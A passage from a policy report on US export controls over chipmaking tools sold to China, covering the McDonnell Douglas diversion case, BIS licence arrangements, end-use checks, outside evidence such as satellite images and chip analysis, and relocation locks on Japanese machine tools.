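Officials raised some of these weaknesses during the review. One noted that McDonnell Douglas staff could recognize a part that was not for the Trunkliner but could not tell whether it was for a weapon or another civilian product. Others objected that a meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made.

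The objection to meters is weaker when reviewers know how much work the declared product needs. The hypothetical mature plant with ten scanners needs 400,000 exposures a month. At 275 wafers an hour, that takes about 1,455 machine-hours, or roughly 145 hours a month for each scanner. If each meter showed 430 hours, BIS would know to ask about the other 285, and the owner would have to account for them. The owner might have a good answer, such as growing demand or a lot of rework.

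### Six machines at Nanchang

Defense Department officials had doubted the sale from the start. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the machines had more capacity than 40 Trunkliners required, and in July 1994 news reports suggested that China would build only 20. In August, McDonnell Douglas assured the department that it had a firm contract for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle to amend that contract. The machining centre did not exist yet, so Commerce did not check the site. The day before the approval, the US embassy cabled that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre. Defense officials told GAO that they never received the cable.

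McDonnell Douglas shipped most of the machines between November 1994 and February 1995. On 24 March its staff took an inventory under the licence conditions. They found six machines at the Nanchang Aircraft Company, which made fighters and cruise missiles as well as civilian products, and the rest at two sites in the port city of Tianjin. CATIC said it lacked the room to store them together. One of the six at Nanchang was a hydraulic press that stretches sheet metal over a mould. Someone had put up a building specially for it, but the building had no electricity. The other five were still in their crates.

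The storage rule and the company's own inventory exposed the diversion. The meters and quarterly reports played no part because they were required only once the machines were installed. US officials could not confirm what the company had found at Nanchang because the Chinese government objected to American checks after shipment. GAO had already concluded the year before, in *Export Controls* (1995), that licensing and monitoring could not ensure that such exports to China stayed away from sensitive users. Commerce and State Department officials agreed.

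Six weeks after learning of the diversion, Commerce told McDonnell Douglas to gather the machines at one site in Tianjin and suspended the licences for four large machines that had not yet shipped. The company asked instead to leave the six at Nanchang, where they would make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. Commerce refused, and in February 1996 it approved a move to Shanghai, where the Trunkliner's final assembly was to take place. It attached similar conditions, set a 120-day deadline, and required reports on the machines' location until they were running. The last pieces of the press reached Shanghai in August 1996, sixteen months after McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion in writing. Staff there told GAO that they already had two presses and did not plan to use this one.

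Commerce's enforcement office opened a formal investigation only in November 1995, after the Defense Department asked for one. The investigators concluded that three Chinese companies, including CATIC, had "knowingly violated" US rules, according to Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds*. The Los Angeles field office wanted to suspend CATIC's access to US exports. Headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for such an order, which officials said was meant to prevent an imminent violation, not to punish a past one. The Justice Department eventually brought a 16-count criminal indictment against McDonnell Douglas, CATIC and its affiliates, as reported in FreightWaves' *DOJ INDICTS MCDONNELL DOUGLAS, CATIC FOR ILLEGAL EXPORTS TO CHINA*. McDonnell Douglas had found and reported the diversion itself, so its indictment is unlikely to have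 encouraged other sellers to look closely for diversions.

The case resembles a sale to SMIC in several ways. A state-linked buyer with both civilian and military connections ordered machines that could serve either kind of plant. It promised to use them at a particular site, and it ordered more than the declared work needed. The case is also a documented example of a crated tool going to a different address from the one on the paperwork.

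The McDonnell Douglas case is a much weaker guide to what happens after installation. Its diversion was easy to detect because Nanchang is far from Beijing and anyone who counted the crates could see that six were missing. An inspector could more easily overlook a tool moved to SMIC's neighbouring building, and a tool that stayed in place but etched wafers from next door would pass every inventory. McDonnell Douglas also had unusual leverage. The Trunkliner programme was reportedly worth about $1 billion, against $5 million for the machine tools, and CATIC still wanted the four machines that Commerce had held back. Most of SMIC's listed companies already face a presumption of denial, so the threat of another refusal is less of a deterrent, although they still need parts and service.

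### The Restricted Fabrication Facility exception

In December 2024 BIS created a licence exception for plants such as Wuhan Xinxin and wrote its conditions into the regulations. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C72* (2024), a notice to exporters, describes these plants as facing entity-based restrictions but not currently making advanced-node chips. The full terms are in BIS's *License Exception Restricted Fabrication “Facility” (RFF)*, last amended in January 2025.

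Suppose an American company wants to ship a tool to such a plant on 1 June 2027. It would proceed as follows:

1. **Check that the tool qualifies.** The exception leaves out four classes of chipmaking and inspection equipment, along with related software and technology. These include the advanced-only tools and the sensitive node-agnostic tools of class 3B993. The exception also does not apply if another rule requires a licence, or if a listed company that is not eligible takes part in the sale.
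2. **Notify BIS by 17 April**, 45 days before shipment, giving the user's name and address, a description of the tool, its price and the expected shipping date.
3. **Report the installation within 30 days.** If engineers finish on 1 September, the company has until 1 October to tell BIS what it installed, where and when.
4. **Report a change of use within one business day** of learning that the plant has turned to advanced-node production.
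5. **Confirm every 1 February** that nobody is using the tool to make advanced-node chips. This continues for as long as the company services the tool, and for at least five years after the last service.

If the company last serviced the tool in March 2030, it would have to make eight confirmations, from February 2028 to February 2035. Five of them would come after its engineers had stopped visiting.

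BIS does not have to approve the April notice, and if the agency does nothing, the sale goes ahead. But 45 days is long enough for officials to compare the order with the plant's earlier purchases and, if the comparison concerns them, to send the seller an is-informed letter.

BIS also barred the plant from running, installing, maintaining or repairing a specified group of more sensitive machines with the ordinary goods it buys under the exception. For example, the plant may not buy a pump for a plain etcher and then fit it to a restricted one. That diversion would be nearly invisible from outside, so BIS would be relying on someone inside the plant to notice it.

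### What a seller can know

BIS requires the seller to have "confirmed" the tool's use each year but does not define what counts as confirmation. A letter from the customer would be the easiest evidence to get but the least useful, since a customer that had diverted a tool would presumably sign one too.

The seller learns more from service visits, but how much depends on the job. An engineer who helps tune an etching recipe learns how narrow and deep the cuts are, which is a fair indication of the node. An engineer who replaces a valve may learn nothing, and one who services a cleaning tool will often see the same settings whether the wafers are for 28 nm or 7 nm chips. Orders for parts help a little, because a plant that uses up parts much faster than its declared output would suggest is making either different chips or more of the declared ones. The seller could learn more from records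 inside the machine if the owner let it read them.

None of this is available once service ends. The seller must still report to BIS every February, but it may know only what is public about the building.

Because one employee's knowledge may count as the company's, the one-business-day deadline could start when a field engineer sees something odd, long before a lawyer at headquarters hears of it. A company that inspects carefully is therefore more likely to have something to report, and it could lose the customer by reporting it. The guidance against self-blinding is meant to counter this, but BIS would find it hard to prove that a seller had chosen not to look.

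Even so, the exception gives BIS a record of each tool's address, price and installation date, and a written statement that it can use against a seller who lied. A seller that ships to an unlisted plant without needing a licence files none of these reports. As of early December 2026, such shipments can include sales to SMIC's Lingang plant. BIS may know more about the tools going into Wuhan Xinxin than about those going into a new SMIC building.

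### Licences held by the plant

Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC also run plants in China, and several of these make chips that US rules class as advanced. Samsung's plant in Xian makes NAND with about 200 layers, above the threshold of 128. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes 16 nm chips, which Asia Financial calls mature but US rules define as advanced logic. These plants are restricted under the technical test, but BIS has continued to let them receive American tools.

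After the October 2022 controls, BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix waivers. A year later, it replaced the waivers by expanding the two companies' validated end-user status (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The arrangement covered nearly everything the plants needed except EUV equipment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The programme reviewed buyers rather than individual sales. The committee that manages the Entity List looked at whether a candidate did only civilian work, how well it had complied with US controls and whether it could keep the required records, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). BIS's application requirements made candidates accept limits on use and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), validated plants also had to report yearly and open their records to periodic review.

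On 29 August 2025, BIS announced the end of this arrangement for foreign-owned chip plants. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it complained that no American-owned plant had the same privilege, and said it would license what the foreign-owned plants needed to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. The status ended on 31 December 2025. In *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the rule that revoked the authorizations of Samsung, SK hynix and the Dalian plant SK hynix had bought from Intel, BIS estimated that suppliers would file an extra 1,000 licence applications a year.

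BIS avoided much of that paperwork by issuing yearly licences to the plants themselves. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026), another notice to exporters, explains that the plant's agent in the United States obtains the licence, and the plant gives each supplier the licence number and the terms that apply to that supplier. TSMC said its licence for Nanjing lets it receive controlled goods without separate licences for each vendor. The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026) reports that the yearly licences also limit quantities.

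| Arrangement | Who holds the authorisation | What BIS sees before shipment | Who reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | The seller | One sale | Mostly the seller, if the licence says so |
| Restricted Fabrication Facility exception | Nobody, since no licence is needed | A notice 45 days ahead | The seller |
| Validated end-user | The plant | The buyer, reviewed before approval | The plant, yearly |
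| Yearly plant licence | The plant | The year's needs for the whole site | Terms not public |

The yearly licence handles spare capacity better than an ordinary one because BIS can compare a whole year's purchases with what the plant makes. An owner cannot split a suspiciously large order among several suppliers so that each application looks modest. However, BIS depends on the plant to pass on the terms accurately and on its owner to be truthful about its needs.

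### Why the owner matters

BIS has also given this kind of trust to Chinese companies, including SMIC and Hua Hong Grace. But foreign parents have more to lose, because Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC depend on American tools for their much larger operations at home. Washington could punish a breach in Xian or Nanjing by restricting supplies to South Korea or Taiwan. BIS can also work through a friendly government, as it did with Seoul when it widened the validated end-user arrangement in 2023. SMIC's main plants are all in China, and the Chinese government owns shares in the company and could order it to ignore a licence.

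The foreign companies also have less reason to divert tools. SMIC's advanced line is short of tools that its mature plants can still obtain. TSMC can make better chips in Taiwan with machines it buys freely, so it gains little by moving an etcher from Nanjing to another plant. The remaining risk is that someone other than the parent company diverts the tools. McCaul's point that Chinese law can compel a company to hand over any item applies as much to a Samsung plant in Xian as to a SMIC plant in Shanghai, and neither a promise from Seoul nor a yearly licence would prevent that.

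Even with a cooperative owner, the wording of a condition can cause trouble. BIS said in 2025 that it would not license an "upgrade" or "expansion", and the companies and the Commerce Department have been arguing about both words since. According to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*, a Reuters report from October 2026, Samsung is converting its Xian plant from about 200 layers to 286. Samsung says it is not expanding capacity, which may be true if capacity is measured in wafers, but each wafer will hold about 43 per cent more data if storage rises in step with the number of layers. Samsung calls the work an upgrade and says it complies with US rules. Reuters could not establish which licences BIS had granted for it.

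One source told Reuters that SK hynix may make NAND with up to 240 layers at Dalian, where it now makes 192-layer chips. A layer limit is easier to enforce than a ban on upgrades, because anyone can buy a finished chip, cut it open and count the layers.

SK hynix also wants to equip a second building at Dalian. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports the company's argument that this would not add capacity, because it built the cleanroom in 2023 and the space is merely empty. That is hard to accept given the Korean press reports, cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*, that the building would add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and raise the site's capacity by half. BIS could have avoided the dispute by setting the limit in wafers a month.

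SK hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had made a planned $45 billion factory complex in New York conditional on approval of the Dalian licences. From late August, its executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times and rewrote the applications with the department, which neither approved nor formally refused them. On 4 December 2026, New York officials said Solidigm had dropped the project, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. A weaker NAND market contributed to the decision, and the licences were still pending that day.

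## Checking after delivery: inspections and outside evidence

A licence condition is of little use unless someone finds out when the owner breaks it. BIS can send an official to the plant, but in China this needs the government's consent, which China withheld in the McDonnell Douglas case. BIS can also rely on the companies that service the plant's machines, or look for evidence the owner does not control, such as satellite images, sales records and the finished chips.

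### How an end-use check works in China

In an *end-use check*, US officials visit a foreign company that buys or handles American goods. According to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*, BIS can run one before deciding on a licence (a pre-licence check) or after the goods arrive (a post-shipment verification). It can also check goods that needed no licence, so it could ask to see an etcher at SMIC's unlisted Lingang plant.

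The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) concerns exports to Russia and Belarus but describes the inspection procedure BIS uses everywhere. A specialist uses licensing records, shipping records and intelligence reports to pick a shipment, then asks the exporter for the licence and its conditions, the invoice, the transport papers and, if possible, pictures of the product. BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer, a BIS official posted abroad, arranges the visit through the US embassy.

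For China, BIS bases officers at the embassy in Beijing, and the Chinese commerce ministry has to agree to their visits. The present arrangement dates from April 2004, when the two governments agreed on procedures after years of American complaints about poor cooperation, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. The same ministry also vouches for buyers before a sale. The buyer generally has to get an End-User Statement from it for licence applications covering control-list items worth more than $50,000.

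At the plant, the officer tries to account for the goods and confirm that the company is using them as declared. The officer may collect photographs, emails and shipping documents, and then recommends one of three ratings. *Favourable* means the company is complying. *Unfavourable* means there are signs of a breach, such as a machine in the wrong place. *Unverified* means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company restricted access or the officer could not find the goods. Neither the guide nor the audit describes any right to read a plant's process recipes or production records, which would show what a machine had been making.

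### When China refuses a check

The Chinese government allowed no end-use checks for more than two years before October 2022, a BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS responded in February 2022 by adding 33 Chinese companies to its *Unverified List*, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm.

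A seller can still supply a company on this list, but with more paperwork. According to Mondaq's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down On Uncooperative Foreign Governments*, licence exceptions no longer apply, and the seller must file an electronic export record. If the goods need no licence, the seller must first get a signed statement from the buyer that gives the end use and address and promises not to divert them. A chip plant on the list could therefore no longer receive tools under the Restricted Fabrication Facility exception.

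Under a rule issued on 7 October 2022, a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" could lead to a company's addition to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022). Under a memorandum issued the same day, if a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process for the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began immediately, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. These companies included Yangtze Memory, which BIS had added to the list that day.

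Pan, a South China Morning Post reporter, wrote the next month that the change was forcing Chinese companies to ask US officials for checks. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after the policy began. According to LexBlog, the first companies BIS moved to the Entity List for lack of government cooperation were nine Russian ones.

By mid-2026 the threat of listing had become less convincing. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters report from June, said that BIS had published no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. An interagency committee had approved more than 100 companies for listing, including the memory chipmaker CXMT, but the administration held back the listings to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. The Chinese ministry could therefore reasonably doubt that refusing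 a check would lead to a listing.

BIS has also been slow to use the milder Unverified List. In the Russia and Belarus cases that the inspector general examined, officers could not complete 94 checks over two years. BIS listed the companies from only eight of those checks, and specialists admitted that they should have nominated the companies from another 19.

The two deadlines put little pressure on the SMIC companies already on the Entity List. They matter more for SMIC's unlisted plants, Hua Hong and start-ups such as Pengjin, which could lose access to most American tools.

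### How many checks BIS makes

The latest detailed count of post-shipment checks in China comes from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. It covers checks BIS approved in mainland China and Hong Kong, for goods of every kind. The US fiscal year runs from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks approved |
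|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |

The total is 642 checks, or about one for every 14,600 exports. BIS reasonably objected to a similar ratio in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many of the rest, such as farm goods, pose no security risk. A comparison with chipmaking tools is more useful. Applied Materials alone sold SMIC 180 tools between 2016 and 2020, slightly more than the number of checks BIS approved for all goods in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024.

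The figures also overstate how often officers visited mainland plants. China allowed no checks in fiscal 2021 or 2022, so most of the 146 checks approved in those years were presumably in Hong Kong or never took place. The auditors found 99 checks still open in BIS's case system, including 23 that nobody had carried out. The other 76 were past the deadline for closing them, which is 10 days after a favourable result and five days after any other. Half of these had been open for more than a year.

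Because specialists had not closed the cases, BIS failed to open preliminary investigations in five of them and failed to add Chinese companies to an internal watch list in 13. BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the audit. They accepted its recommendations but disputed its finding that enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

BIS has few people to carry out the visits. In fiscal 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, in ten locations, and it recorded 2,988 checks worldwide over the two years. Special agents travelling from the United States did some of these checks, but if the twelve staff abroad had done them all, each would have made about 125 a year, or one every two working days. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) counted 12 officers abroad in June 2025.

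By July 2026 the number had grown to 25, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Kessler, who heads BIS, was counting "enforcement officials", which may be a broader category, so the number of officers who make checks may not have doubled. BIS wants 65 officials abroad in fiscal 2027 and an increase from 299 to 669 positions in its whole enforcement unit. Kessler told Congress that the present staff have more cases and leads than they can handle.

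More officers would help most in countries that welcome them. In China, BIS also needs the ministry's consent, and it has to choose the right shipments to check. Its specialists do this by searching millions of shipping records by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist searched the previous 12 months of records, while another went back up to five years.

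### What one visit can establish

A visit can confirm that a machine with a particular serial number was at a particular address on a particular day. That would have exposed the six machines at Nanchang, and it would expose a tool that an owner had sent to the wrong building or moved later.

A visit, like an inventory, reveals much less when a company moves wafers between plants rather than tools. At the hypothetical mature plant, an officer could find all ten immersion scanners in place and rate the check favourable, even if the six spares had printed 7 nm wafers from the plant next door the month before. Partly finished 28 nm and 7 nm wafers look much alike to a visitor.

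Advance notice makes it easier for an owner to hide work done for a restricted plant. Suppose a permitted plant processes wafers for a restricted plant next door on five days in each 30-day month. A surprise visit on a random day would have a one-in-six chance of coinciding with that work, but with notice the owner could do it on other days. Moving a tool to the restricted plant is harder to hide, because the owner would have to bring it back for the visit and return it afterwards, and the restricted plant would lose its output in the meantime. An announced visit is therefore still a fairly good way to check where a large machine is, but less so for an inspection tool that workers can move easily.

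### Field engineers as witnesses

The engineers who install and repair chipmaking tools see far more of a plant than BIS officers do. They return to the same machines, know which model and serial number belong where, and may learn from a customer's complaints what process a machine is running. An engineer can notice that an etcher is missing, or that the plant has one the supplier sold to a different plant.

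The October 2022 rules removed many of these witnesses from the plants where they would be most useful. Because Americans could no longer support advanced Chinese plants, US toolmakers stopped on-site and remote maintenance there, according to McGuire. They can still service machines at mature plants, though parts for a listed plant need a licence.

If SMIC moved an American etcher from Lingang to SMSC's advanced plant, the supplier's engineer might notice it was missing from Lingang, and SMIC might say it was in storage. No American engineer would be at SMSC to see it arrive.

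Dutch and Japanese engineers working in Chinese plants might notice a diverted American tool. McGuire testified that allied companies still keep staff on site at advanced plants, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and that China probably could not keep its immersion scanners running without ASML's help. A Dutch engineer could notice an American etcher nearby but might not know its licence history and has no obvious reason to report it to Washington. McGuire wants the United States to restrict allied servicing too. That would deprive the plants of expert help but also remove the foreigners best placed to see what equipment the plants have.

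At least one supplier to SMIC has reported its own export violations. Mondaq's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million For Unlicensed Transfers To China's SMIC* describes how the Shanghai affiliate of Exyte, a German engineering company, arranged 13 transfers of equipment from Chinese suppliers to SMIC between March 2021 and March 2022. The 884 items, worth about $2.8 million, included flowmeters, pressure transmitters and controllers for chip plants. Exyte discovered the violations and disclosed them to BIS, which imposed the penalty in January 2026, almost four years after the last transfer. The case shows that a supplier's own records can reveal transactions inside China that US officials would otherwise have trouble finding. It involved unlicensed supply to a listed company, however, and does not show that SMIC moved tools between plants.

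### Satellite images and trade records

Before most of the tools arrive, satellite images can show that a plant exists, how quickly it is growing and whether a bridge connects it to a neighbour. Patel and colleagues spotted Pengjin's site while its cleanroom was still under construction. Officials were slower to act, and thirteen months later McGuire told Congress that Huawei-linked plants across the street from listed ones were still missing from the Entity List.

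Satellite images could help show whether a plant such as Hua Hong's Fab 8a was really under construction, but they cannot show the machines inside a building or who controls the company that owns it.

Trade records show machines crossing a border. American exporters must file an electronic record for almost any control-list item they ship to China, even if it is low-value or needs no licence. BIS can therefore find out who was supposed to receive an etcher sent from the United States to an unlisted SMIC plant. These filings do not cover a machine shipped to China from an American company's factory in Malaysia.

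Published trade figures show how large the trade is, but not which plants received the machines. McGuire reported in November 2025 that chipmaking tools had been the largest or second-largest export to China in 2024 from each of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Many of those machines would have been running for months by the time McGuire reported this. Even the confidential filings stop at delivery, so a later move between Chinese plants does not appear unless someone reports it. Border records miss moves like the Exyte transfers, for example, because the transfers began with suppliers already in China.

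### Sales by customer and counts of tools

Toolmakers know who paid for their machines, but an investigator who combines several companies' records can see much more than any one supplier. The House Select Committee on the CCP did this in an October 2025 report, summarised by McGuire. Five Chinese chipmakers now under comprehensive US controls (SMIC Beijing, SwaySure, PST, SiEn and Yangtze Memory) were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to Chinese customers that US companies could not supply, while their total sales to China grew by only 50 per cent.

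These figures became public between ten months and almost four years after the sales. Many of the sales may also have been legal, because the United States added SwaySure and SiEn to the Entity List only in December 2024 and companies in allied countries faced different rules. A customer's name also does not show which building received a machine.

Sales records would be a better test of diversion if officials compared types of tool as well as totals. A plant needs scanners, etchers, deposition tools and cleaning tools in roughly predictable proportions. If a supposedly mature plant bought enough etchers for 100,000 wafers a month but enough scanners for only 30,000, the extra etchers might be in storage, set aside until more scanners arrive, or in use on a neighbouring plant's wafers. No single toolmaker would see this pattern in its own sales, since ASML sells the immersion scanners and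 the etchers come mostly from other companies.

The count of scanners gives a rough check on the whole country. According to McGuire, China bought 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Using the earlier assumptions of 118,800 exposures per scanner each month and 10 per mature wafer, one year's purchases could support

90 × 118,800 ÷ 10 = about 1.07 million wafers a month.

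These are 300 mm wafers, and SMIC's total capacity, converted to the same size, is about 450,000 wafers a month. The 2024 scanners could therefore serve more than twice that capacity, and could still serve more than all of it even if each mature wafer needed 20 exposures.

McGuire calls this stockpiling, and the arithmetic makes that plausible. But memory makers also bought scanners, and Chinese companies were building several new plants. Some buyers may run their scanners more slowly or less often than the calculation assumes. A national total cannot show whether any particular plant has more scanners than it needs. To determine that, BIS would need purchase records and reliable output figures for each building.

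### Analysis of finished chips

A laboratory can buy a finished chip, cut through it and measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Those dimensions identify the type of process, and often the foundry, because each foundry's designs have recognisable differences. In July 2022 the research company TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip with a 7 nm-class process, about a year after the mining machines had reportedly gone on sale. In September 2023 TechInsights analysed the chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro within days of the phone going on sale, but SMIC must have started making the chips months earlier, since a wafer takes weeks or months to finish.

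Chip analysis is the most direct evidence that SMIC can make advanced chips, but it is weak evidence of where SMIC makes them. SMIC can run the same process in more than one building, and a finished chip does not show which machines made it. This limits what chip analysis can show about SMIC's unlisted plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. McGuire said evidence suggests that these plants, publicly described as 28 nm sites, are working well below 28 nm, but did not specify the evidence. If a laboratory found a new 14 nm SMIC chip, it could not tell whether the chip came from Lingang or SMSC.

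A chip's brand does not always show where the chip was made. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through intermediaries, so an advanced Huawei chip did not necessarily come from a Chinese plant. A laboratory can help settle the question by comparing the chip with TSMC's known processes.

The table compares how well each method could detect the main diversion routes. A method rated "weak" could raise suspicion but would need other evidence. The table leaves out the movement of spare parts and staff, which all these methods would usually miss.

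| Method | Tool moved after installation | Tool delivered elsewhere | Wafers from a restricted plant | Purchase by an unlisted sister company | Plant turns to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Weak |
| Supplier's engineers | Yes | Yes | Weak | Weak | Yes |
| Satellite images | No | No | Weak | Weak | No |
| Export filings and customs data | No | Weak | No | Weak | Weak |
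| Sales by customer | No | No | Weak | Yes | Weak |
| Tool counts against capacity | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Chip analysis | No | No | No | No | Weak |

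## Checking after delivery: sensors, logs and locks in the tool

Inspectors visit a plant only occasionally. Between visits, a chipmaking tool could in principle report its location and what it is doing, or stop running after someone moves it. Japanese makers of machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, began fitting locks of this kind in about 2007. They sell heavily to China, so their experience is the best guide to what a lock on an etcher or scanner might achieve.

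### Machine tools that lock when someone moves them

Precise machine tools can make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons, so Japan requires a license to export the better ones, and the buyer signs a pledge about use, resale and relocation. To back up the pledge, a detector inside the machine senses when it has been moved and stops it from restarting until someone enters a code from the maker. According to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*, the Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak decided to fit detectors to all its new machines, and the code changes after every move so that an owner cannot reuse an old one. The head of Mazak's American business accepted that some customers might be reluctant to buy.

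Makers detect movement in at least two ways. Ono (2014), in *Relocation detection method and relocation detection unit*, a patent assigned to the toolmaker DMG Mori Seiki, describes a unit that measures acceleration and integrates the readings over time. Integrating acceleration once gives speed, and integrating it twice gives distance, but small errors build up quickly. A constant sensor error of 0.001 metres per second squared produces a false movement of

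½ × 0.001 × 60² = 1.8 metres

after one minute and 180 metres after ten.

Satellite positioning does not drift, but it works poorly indoors. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes how the company uses it. An export control employee registers the position where the customer will install the machine and the name of a colleague who will visit. The colleague takes a reading on site, and the machine stays locked unless the reading matches the registered position. Because this check happens before first use, it would also expose a machine that was sent to a different city in its crate, as the McDonnell Douglas machines were.

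The legal basis is METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice from the Japanese trade ministry. Buyers normally have to promise that they will get the exporter's consent before moving a machine. METI waives this for moves within the country that leave ownership and the right of use unchanged, if the machine has a detector and its maker confirms that:

- the detector will reliably disable the machine after a move to another factory, another building on the same site or another floor of the same building;
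- the maker controls the code and gives it to nobody without the exporter's approval;
- the maker asks for that approval each time someone requests the code.

The exporter promises to check at each request whether the buyer has broken a specified part of its pledge. METI was thus offering less paperwork in return for a lock on the tool. Its standard would suit chip plants well, because US rules treat each building as a separate facility, and a restricted building may be only a few hundred metres from a permitted one.

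In March 2014 METI also made detectors a condition of "stock sales", in which a dealer imports machines before it has found customers for them. The change allowed such sales to China and India for the first time, but it added a burden on sales to other countries. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a petition from a Japanese trade-control body, asked METI to exempt seven of those countries, including Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. Companies complained that a detector made small lathes uncompetitive on price, and that companies without a local service network had to send someone from Japan to type in the password.

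### How owners have got round the locks

Machine tools still account for most of the broken pledges that Japanese exporters report, according to *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), by the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) and CISTEC. The two bodies asked METI not to count a case as a breach if the relocation detector had tripped and the machine could no longer cut. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the machine, its control panel and its serial number. The request suggests that owners were moving machines without permission and that at least some of the locks were working. Neither METI nor the makers seem to have published how many machines the locks have stopped.

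The worst known losses are of lathes made by Tsugami. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports, citing Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, that Japanese investigators found more than 300 of them had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 have turned up in Russia. Japan ordered Tsugami to drop the intermediaries and stop supporting the machines in Russia, since nobody could disable them remotely. It is unclear whether any of the lathes had a relocation detector. If they did, someone must have defeated it or obtained the code.

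StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025), an investigation by a Ukrainian research group, puts Russian imports of Tsugami lathes and parts at over $62 million in 2024, up from $2–3 million a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For the investigation, journalists posed as Russian buyers and approached a Chinese dealer, which eventually said it could not supply Japanese-made machines but offered any model from Tsugami's factory in China. A condition on exports from Japan has much less effect on machines that a Japanese company builds elsewhere.

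Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* reports that Russian companies have hired specialists to disable GPS tracking on machines, and that intermediaries ask the maker for software updates on the real user's behalf when a machine has no tracker. DMG Mori (2024) conceded it could not rule out illegal deliveries to Russia by third parties, and said it was fitting more devices that detect when a machine is moved.

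Relocation locks also affect honest owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes the legitimate owner of an expensive milling machine who found that moving it at all would shut it down until the manufacturer sent a code. A lock can also trip without a move, since the warning plate reproduced in JMTBA's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024) mentions excessive vibration as well as relocation. JMTBA tells users to consult the supplier before moving a machine, even when a government has asked for the move. A lock would still trip if a government ordered the move, while a promise may not hold up against such an order, as McCaul argued about Chinese law.

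The maker's control over service may deter misuse more than the lock does. In a companion guide, JMTBA (2024) warns that a buyer who breaks its pledge may lose service on its other machines, even those it has used properly, so a chipmaker with dozens of tools from one supplier would have a lot to lose.

### What chipmaking tools already record and control

A modern chip plant already collects much of the evidence that BIS would want. Each 300 mm wafer has an identity mark, and the boxes that carry wafers have electronic tags. A tool's computer logs which wafers the tool processed, when, and with which recipe, and sends the data to the plant's central production system. Suppliers use the logs to diagnose faults, sometimes through a remote connection, but the plant's owner decides how much suppliers can see. The logs would quickly show whether the ten scanners at the hypothetical mature plant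 were printing 28 nm wafers or 7 nm ones, but neither the supplier nor BIS normally has a right to read them for that purpose.

Suppliers know less about where tools end up. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, said many companies could already track their tools to some extent, but he had also found makers that "had no idea where they were after multiple points of sale" (Export Compliance Daily, *Regulators Could Mandate Location Tracking for Certain Chip Exports, Expert Says*, 2024). These makers often face no legal liability for later resales, so they have little reason to find out.

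Makers also keep some control through software. Graphien expected ASML to respond to the overlay limits of October 2023 by shipping the same NXT:1980Di scanner with software that reduced its accuracy, which ASML could reverse if the rules changed or another chipmaker bought the machine. Software can limit the lens aperture too. With 0.27 in the resolution formula, which Graphien gives as the lowest factor an immersion scanner can use in practice, cutting the aperture from 1.35 to 1.1 raises the smallest printable feature from

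0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 39 nm to 0.27 × 193 ÷ 1.1 = 47 nm.

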